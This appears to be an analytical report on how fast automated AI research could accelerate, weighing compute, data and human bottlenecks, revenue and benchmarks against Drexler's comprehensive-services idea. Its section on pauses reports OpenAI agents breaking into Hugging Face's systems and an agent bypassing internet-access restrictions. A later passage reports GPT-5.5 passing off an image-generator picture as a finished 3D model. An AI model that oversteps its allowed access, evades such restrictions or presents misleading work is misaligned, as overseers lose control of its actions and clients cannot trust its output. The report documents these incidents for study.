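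Both figures are too high. The first relies on the inflated fourfold uplift, and the second attributes all revenue growth to better models, although some came from customers learning to use the models they had. With a twofold uplift, the total is below 0.8. Investors rather than customers have also provided most of the money for AI laboratories, so spending can change even when revenue doesn't. Still, the calculation suggests that the economic loop may be as strong as the research loop, and that leaving it out understates the likelihood of self-sustaining acceleration.

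The economic loop is slower, however. A new algorithm can spread through a laboratory in days, whereas a company has to earn or raise money, order chips and wait for someone to build a data centre. Chip prices also rise significantly when the whole industry buys more, although a single company's purchases have little effect on them.

Forethought separates the hardware side into two loops. AI could help design better chips, or it could help produce more of them. Forethought thinks the design loop has about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration alone, and the production loop about 80%. One reason to rate production highest is that building a second factory doesn't require a new idea, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas matters less. Forethought bases these odds on mathematical work that was still to be published and offers only qualitative arguments for them.

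Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, have since built a formal model in which research in each sector of the economy makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the research tasks in other sectors. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, unlike the modest 5%, because AI had taken over little of the direction of research by late 2026. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

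## What could slow automated AI research?

Over the next few years, a shortage of chips is the most likely limit on automated AI research. Researchers need chips for experiments and for ever larger training runs, and the leading companies can't keep taking a larger share of the world's supply forever. Work that people still do also slows research, but AI is taking over more of it. In November 2026, METR saw nothing that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

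### The work people still do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do eight weeks' worth of it ten times as fast. That part now takes 0.8 weeks and the rest still takes two, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of k, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

An AI that did its part a hundred times as fast would raise the speed-up only to 4.8 times. If it finished its part instantly, the other two weeks of work would remain, so the project could go at most 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The same limit is why faster coding could at most double a researcher's output in the strictest of Kwa's cases.

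A team can reach this cap by reorganising its work. In the example, people have nothing to do for 0.8 weeks while the AI works. If they work on another project meanwhile, each project takes two weeks of their time instead of ten, and they finish five times as many projects a year.

To get past the cap of 5, people have to spend less time on each project. They might read only the results that have passed automatic checks, or prefer problems where a program can score the answer. If this cut their time on each project from two weeks to one, the cap would rise to 10. But they would miss some errors they used to catch.

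AI can also take over more of the remaining work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency brings research closer to the cap, but only a smaller human share raises the cap. If each doubling of the technology level halved that share, two doublings would cut it from 20% to 5% and raise the cap in the simple example from 5 to 20. People would still slow research at every point but never stop it. The model leaves out chip shortages.

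Nobody has measured how fast the human share is shrinking. AI still had little part in choosing research directions in late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI working alone to optimise algorithms may quickly reach diminishing returns, as many researchers have informally observed. If so, running the agents for longer adds little until someone thinks of a new approach. However, METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more to research on its own. The need for people was clearly slowing research in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show whether this will last two more years or ten.

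### Chips for experiments

A laboratory that automated all its researchers' work would still have to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace compute. The two are substitutes if more or better researchers can make the same progress with fewer chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. They are complements if adding one helps little without adding the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

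A standard formula, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

research effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies research labour by a hundred while the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | Growth in research effort | Most that extra labour could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 1 | 10x | no limit |
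| 2 | 30x | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ. They worked out that if σ is below 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could cause explosive progress only if each improvement in algorithms made the next proportional improvement easier to find. A fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

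Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the change in their compute per employee reveals σ:

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But the equation assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful whatever the size of the best models. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, they need more compute per experiment as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of the equation that counted near-frontier experiments instead of units of compute, and it gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate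 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same shift in spending, from staff towards compute, because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a full-sized experiment. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold. A unit of compute is now cheaper, so the shift suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But a full-sized experiment costs five times as much as before, and spending a larger share of the budget on something that has become so expensive suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

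Neither estimate is reliable. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The second version is more affected by poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the regression's estimate depends only on changes in headcount. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though it may define these categories differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

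The main reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute that one full-size trial would use. Anthropic's Science of Scaling group does this kind of work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes how the group tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a model.

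However, human researchers already extrapolate from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change whether progress explodes, so AI would have to keep getting better at it. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the laboratory train a more capable frontier model, and experiments then have to grow to match it.

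Some practical evidence suggests that ideas can't easily replace chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch considers this a huge handicap for the Chinese companies, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. But they also have less compute for training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having less compute for experiments.

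The same question affects how much of Anthropic's speed-up AI caused. METR's best guess was 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50%. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. Some of the credit should then go to the compute. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

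software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, without extra compute, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace of progress. If research compute also doubled relative to its old trend, AI would only have to double research labour. Doubling labour without the extra compute would raise the pace by only 46%, rather than 100%.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for research. However, METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal compute figures, while Tadepalli reasons from the company's incentives. One could also count the extra compute as part of AI's contribution, since AI's help made it worth buying. But a speed-up counted this way would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

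Laboratories could measure more directly how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper. Until someone does this, the shortage could be anything from a minor nuisance to a limit that lasts as long as AI labour grows faster than the supply of chips.

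### Chips for larger training runs

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be worth much. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that pretraining algorithms had improved faster for frontier-sized models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute, capability rises to 400, because the larger run can use more of what researchers have already discovered. Automated researchers could therefore produce many good ideas that don't improve capability until the laboratory gets more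 chips.

Real algorithms are unlikely to be this extreme, since Gundlach's group still found yearly gains of 1.5x for small models. At that rate, a lab that stopped growing its training runs would keep improving its algorithms, but much more slowly. Epoch AI warns that all such estimates are very uncertain, and that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some of them nearly tenfold.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because others still own or use most AI compute. This can't continue indefinitely, because a laboratory that started with 10% of the world's AI chips and grew its stock fivefold a year, while the total grew 3.3-fold, would need all of them in under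 six years. Epoch expects the top laboratories' growth to become more closely tied to total chip production within a few years. Avoiding a slowdown would require chip production to grow faster, but the industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Chips also need memory and electricity. An AI processor without enough fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data, and a finished data centre can't run without a power connection. New memory factories and power lines take years to build, so AI researchers who work ten times as fast can't remove these shortages quickly. Local opposition also slows construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared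 with a trillion dollars a year.

Each company must also divide scarce chips between customers and researchers. Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in the first quarter of 2026, but it grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. According to *Anthropic CEO*, an article that draws on a CNBC report, the company couldn't buy and install chips fast enough to keep up. Rapid growth in customer demand can therefore leave less compute for research at first, though the revenue later pays for more.

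### Data

Models need chips and also data, including text for pretraining and scorable tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch and the AI researcher Beren Millidge have both argued that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

If they are right, the speed of AI research depends heavily on how fast labs can improve their data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, since a lab can't remove the same bad text twice. Data for later training looks more promising, because AI could help design new tasks. But in 2026, designing these tasks was still among the jobs that OpenAI's agents did worst.

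A lack of data is unlikely to slow progress in programming and mathematics soon, because programs can check many of the answers. Research judgement is harder to teach this way. To teach a model which projects deserve a year of work, someone may have to wait a year to score each choice. A shortage of such data could last a long time, and it would affect the work that people still do. However, Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has let models get more out of the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

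### Waiting for results

Some steps in AI research take the same amount of time no matter how many AI researchers are available. If a training run lasts three months, nobody can study the finished model until the run ends. More chips or better algorithms could shorten the run, but a laboratory that uses those gains to train a larger model will wait as long as before.

So far this has not been a tight limit at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the three unreleased models METR studied finished training in July, August–September and September–October. At that rate, the company gets a new model to learn from every month or two. But the runs may well have overlapped, in which case lessons from one model could have come too late for the next.

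Careful checks take time too. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment while Anthropic was finishing two more models. A company can release or use a model before the checks are complete, so they slow research only if the company waits for them.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to pause some of their work briefly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment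 and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got a new flagship model about a month late.

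Pauses like these delay progress by roughly their own length, but they don't slow it afterwards unless the new safeguards permanently restrict what researchers can do with their agents. OpenAI's researchers were using agents far more in October than in May.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang disagreed. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect.

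Supporting the idea did not commit any company to stop. In June, Anthropic had said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead. Tom's Hardware wrote that this was obviously not going to happen. Companies do have this incentive to continue, and Anthropic went on finishing new models through October. Its commitment to "pacing the frontier" included letting outside evaluators work within the company. Evaluators can show whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but there has to be an agreement first.

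A government could set the pace of AI research for all companies. The Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves, although Cunningham and colleagues note that its reaction to Claude Mythos departed from its earlier hands-off approach. In response to METR's November report, Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said that Congress should want to see the report's unredacted version. Later that month, Tadepalli argued that his findings favour rules that restrict compute for research. Such rules would work well if labour and compute are complements, because AI researchers could achieve little with few chips. If they are strong substitutes, a laboratory could get around much of the restriction by using its chips more cleverly.

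### METR's search for a bottleneck

METR looked directly for most of the technical limits and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent Anthropic's models from improving further in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It said it might be missing important limits.

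Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the judgement, so outsiders can't tell which limits came closest to slowing research or what changed METR's mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic doesn't want to help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason to hide how it gets around a shortage of chips or data.

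METR said it saw no evidence of limits that would prevent further progress. That would still be true if a shortage of experiment compute cut the pace from three times the old rate to twice the old rate. Some accounts made the finding sound stronger than it was. Mowshowitz wrote that there were no clear bottlenecks in the way of full recursive self-improvement, and ETV Bharat reported that researchers had found none holding back Anthropic's progress. METR did conclude that, without visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

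The judgement also covers only the period up to about autumn 2027. Epoch's warning concerns the few years in which the leading laboratories take up most of the world's spare chips, so both could be right.

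## How broad have AI services become?

By late 2026, companies sold a handful of general-purpose models for a wide range of computer work, but the models could do much less of that work to a professional standard without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one broad test but on only 6% of the projects in another. The best published result on the second test is 15.8%.

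AI services can grow in three ways: more people use them, they cover more kinds of task, or they do more of each task without help. A translation service that goes from a million customers to a hundred million has more users but can't do anything new. Drexler claimed that services would cover more tasks with growing skill, so wider coverage and greater independence bear on his claim directly. Extra users matter only indirectly, by paying for research or supplying data. Widely reported figures, especially revenue, mix all three.

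### From separate products to general-purpose models

When Drexler wrote his 2019 report, translation, speech recognition and image recognition were mostly separate products. Engineers trained a separate model for each task on data for that task, so improving a translator did not improve speech recognition. Drexler expected comprehensive services to grow out of specialised systems like these.

A company spends a great deal on training one general-purpose large language model, then adapts it to particular jobs with a little more training or just written instructions. The same model can translate a contract, summarise it and write a program that searches for similar contracts.

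Critics objected that the report had missed general models, which can be adapted to many jobs and so change how quickly services can spread. Suppose each job needs its own specialised model at $100 million, while a general model costs $900 million plus $10 million to adapt it to each job. Three jobs would cost $300 million with specialised models and $930 million with the general one. A hundred jobs would cost $10 billion with specialised models and $1.9 billion with the general one. Automation could therefore start slowly and then reach many jobs at once. Few companies could afford the initial cost of a general model, and a flaw in one could affect every product built on it.

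The criticism is right about how services developed, and it weakens any simple extrapolation of Drexler's second trend. If the next model can add hundreds of services, last year's count is a poor basis for predicting how many there will be. A sudden jump in breadth is less certain, because each generation of language models has been only somewhat more general than the one before.

Four years after the report, Drexler accepted that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. He thought general models still fitted his account, since companies adapt them to narrow roles and their general ability makes this easier. He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that packing many abilities into one system would be more complicated than combining separate services. He wrote that language models had undercut that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that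 general agents might be easier to build than people had thought.

His defence is fair, because he always defined a service by the task it performs, not by the system behind it. It also makes his model harder to refute, because one general system that a company sells for every task would fit it about as well as a thousand narrow ones.

Services now also use other services. An agent can search the web, run programs, operate ordinary desktop software and use another model to generate a picture. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a model that writes small programs to coordinate its tools and whose top setting runs four agents in parallel by default. In one benchmark, language models that had to produce video used Google's Veo model. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, that the language models' work therefore had Veo's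 faults, such as badly rendered text. This is close to the arrangement Drexler described, except that a general model directs the others.

### Revenue and users

Anthropic's filing for investors gives some of the firmest figures on sales of AI services. Daily Sabah reports that the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300% higher than in the same months of 2025, a fourteenfold increase.

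These amounts are booked revenue, which is what the company earned over the period. News reports often give an annualised rate instead, which scales recent revenue, or sometimes recent orders, up to a full year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that this rate is not a standard accounting measure and that companies define it differently.

A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be far higher than the revenue it books over the year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). Its audited revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which relies on a leaked statement that the *Financial Times* verified. Both figures can be right, because a company whose annualised revenue grows from $6 billion to $20 billion over a year at a constant percentage rate books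 only about $12 billion.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token a model processes. Revenue therefore rises when more customers sign up, when they bring new kinds of work, when an agent spends an hour on a job instead of giving a one-minute answer, or when Anthropic takes customers from its rivals. In one week of October 2026, Anthropic received 60.1% of the token spending recorded by the payments company Ramp, whose data cover only part of business spending on AI.

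User counts are simpler but are even weaker evidence of what the services can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

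The share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth, from 18% to 22%, while Anthropic's revenue grew many times over. Much of the extra spending therefore probably came from firms that already used AI and began using it far more. The Census figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm whose agents handle most of its paperwork.

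### What people use the models for

Anthropic's Economic Index measures the range of tasks more directly. It uses Claude to match each conversation in an anonymised sample to a US government list of work tasks. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, in November 2025. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%.

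By February 2026, the share of the top ten had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. But in the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, the top ten's share rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February.

The greater variety of use on Claude.ai seems to come more from changes in who uses it than from new abilities. Programmers were moving their work to the API, and later adopters asked about sports scores, product comparisons and home maintenance. Claude could already have answered most of these questions a year earlier. Personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and the average American wage for the kind of work involved fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

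Coding remained the largest use in February, at 35%. Computer and mathematical work had peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025, and in November it still made up nearly half of API traffic. Computer and mathematical jobs make up only 4% of American employment. People therefore use AI in a great many occupations, but only lightly in most of them.

The Decoder also reports that about 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, up from 36% in Anthropic's first report a year earlier. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of wider coverage, and it shows clear growth. But it counts tasks for which some people used Claude, which is very different from Claude doing a quarter of the work in those occupations.

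The evidence on independence is less clear. Appel and colleagues call a conversation automated if the user mostly hands the task over, and augmented if the user and Claude work on it together or the user is learning. Automated conversations made up 41% of those on Claude.ai in January 2025. They outnumbered augmented ones by August but fell to 45% in November, and the augmented share rose slightly again by February. People who had used Claude for longer were 8.7 percentage points less likely to give it an instruction without following up, so inexperience doesn't explain why so many users stay involved.

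Claude decides more for itself in some products than in others. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in the coding agent Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

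Claude Code users chose stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Claude Sonnet. So a company can make its services more independent by redesigning the product, without changing the model. Usage data is therefore a poor measure of the most a model could do alone. The data also comes from only one company, was sorted by Claude itself, and doesn't include jobs that people never tried to hand over.

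### Two tests that disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether AI can do paid work as well as professionals, but their results differ greatly.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment that meets certain international standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

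The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already sold. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two organizations started with 550 projects from the freelance website Upwork and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. For each project, an AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

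| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them for the test | Clients had paid for them |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, audio, designs, web apps |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, which gives GPT-5.4 a score of 83.0%. In February 2026, the best score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Judges preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in 14%.

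The difference in task length doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5.5 does so much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, and Appel and colleagues saw that pattern in ordinary use of Claude. The pattern evidently doesn't hold for all remote work, so a longer time horizon in software may not bring an equal gain elsewhere.

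The kind of work explains more of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which suit language models. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design software and check how the result looks or sounds, and models are weaker at both.

These projects also have many parts, and a client may reject the whole job because one is missing or wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time. Scale Labs examined failed projects from the first agents it tested and found that 45.6% had poor-quality work, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Some had more than one kind of fault.

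In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface detail. Someone who saw only the picture might have accepted the work.

This problem becomes serious when an AI judges the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' verdicts on earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an automated judge can show which model is better but not how often a client would accept the work.

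OpenAI's recent releases make GDPval results harder to follow for the same reason. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI reported a rating from GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test. As Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI model compares the systems' answers with one another rather than with human work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no score from either version. It reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional jobs in 55 fields, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests continued progress across many kinds of work, though the figures are the company's own.

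Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from a low base. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In the latest published round, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The test has so few projects that Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, but chance could not plausibly account for the whole rise.

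Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, software and review. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more to run. Time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had much more of both than the first agents and still completed under 4% of projects. Whether the gains come from the model or its setup isn't very important for Drexler's purposes, because a service includes its tools and its checker as well as the model.

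Both tests leave out much ordinary work. Each gives the model one complete set of instructions, with no chance to ask the client what they meant. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that needs direct contact with a client, which rules out tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law that adds irrelevant files to make the setting messier. The best score in February was 30%, on tasks that take experts about two hours. They concluded that even near-perfect scores on the three tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, and that workers would hand over more tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

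### What customers gain

AI services have improved and spread, but the gains for the firms that buy them are not yet as clear. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The total benefit could have grown even though the share of firms stayed at 37%, because a firm whose gain grew from $1 million to $100 million would count once in both years. But if agents were already replacing large amounts of paid work across the economy, more firms would probably notice some effect on profit. Many firms may still be paying to reorganise their work, though, and a firm that gains no advantage over its competitors may have to pass the savings on to customers.

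In software, some of the productivity gain from AI is lost between writing code and getting people to use the product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Before a product is released, someone has to decide what to build, test it and fit it together with the rest, and people will download it only if they want it.

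Counts of releases and downloads miss some benefits, such as bug fixes and tools that firms build for their own use. But the gap is still too large to treat the amount of code as a measure of new services. There is a similar gap inside Anthropic, where code output rose far more than the pace of research.

### Do services speed up research?

Drexler expected his two trends to strengthen each other. The most measurable connection between them is sales, which help pay for the chips that research needs. The last column of this table is revenue divided by total operating costs, calculated from figures in Anthropic's filing.

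| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

Anthropic's revenue covered about a ninth of its costs in 2024 and nearly all of them in the first half of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI's reported revenue covered about 38% of its $34 billion in costs, and Anthropic's covered a similar share. These costs include serving customers as well as research, so the table doesn't show how much research the revenue paid for.

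KJZZ also reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion and a net loss of nearly $81 billion in the same six months. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs. The net loss is over a hundred times the operating loss, so almost all of it came from outside the company's operations. Neither figure changes the finding that sales had nearly caught up with operating costs.

Anthropic's spending plans depend on sales it hasn't made yet. It has committed to spend more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, including about $114.5 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Spread evenly, this would be over $50 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $33 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can't cancel many parts of these agreements, or must pay for them even if it doesn't use the computers.

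Some of the money that AI companies spend on compute also comes from the companies that sell it to them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. When Anthropic spends an investor's money on that investor's computers, its compute grows without any customer paying for a service. Investors still invest because they expect revenue, but their expectations can change faster than sales. In October 2026, the share price of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies, fell sharply when investors doubted that it could finance its expansion.

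The spending and the contracts are on record, but the future revenue and the amount of extra research that each dollar of compute will buy are both assumptions. The amount of research per dollar determines the strength of the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Coding agents connect AI services to research directly, not just through revenue, because laboratories sell the same tools that their own researchers use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 internally, the average researcher's daily token output was more than twice the highest level with GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress. METR found that people using AI as an assistant were speeding up work at Anthropic, which is better evidence that the tools help. Coding is also what customers use most, so companies have a commercial reason to improve the ability their researchers need most. Nobody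 has measured how much of the improvement came from customer demand, and laboratories would probably have worked on coding agents without it.

Use can also improve models by supplying feedback, because millions of conversations show a company what its customers want and where a model fails. But a conversation rarely ends with a reliable score, since a user who stops replying may have got what they needed or given up. Feedback is probably most useful in coding, where programs can check the result. No one has published a measurement of how much faster a model improves because more people use it.

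Drexler's idea also requires AI services to help make new services. Agents can now do this in a simple sense. GPT-6 Astra can create a website or web app from a written request, host it and let the user share it. Businesses are also building on Claude, and sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of its API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. No one has counted how many working services agents have built by themselves, but the small rise in software releases suggests that people still do much of the work of turning code into a product.

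Most new services of this kind add to the range of products without making AI more capable. If an agent builds an invoicing app, the model behind the agent is no better at research afterwards. A service strengthens Drexler's feedback only if it improves something that goes into the next model, such as its training tasks, tests or algorithms. OpenAI's agents were still weak at building training tasks and tests in the autumn of 2026.

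## Would comprehensive AI services be superintelligent?

A full range of expert-level AI services would work much faster than people and on a far larger scale, and some definitions count that as superintelligence. But the services might not do anything that the best people couldn't do given enough time. By late 2026, AI seemed to have passed human experts in parts of mathematics and in persuasion, but it still failed most long freelance projects.

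### Building a pump from services

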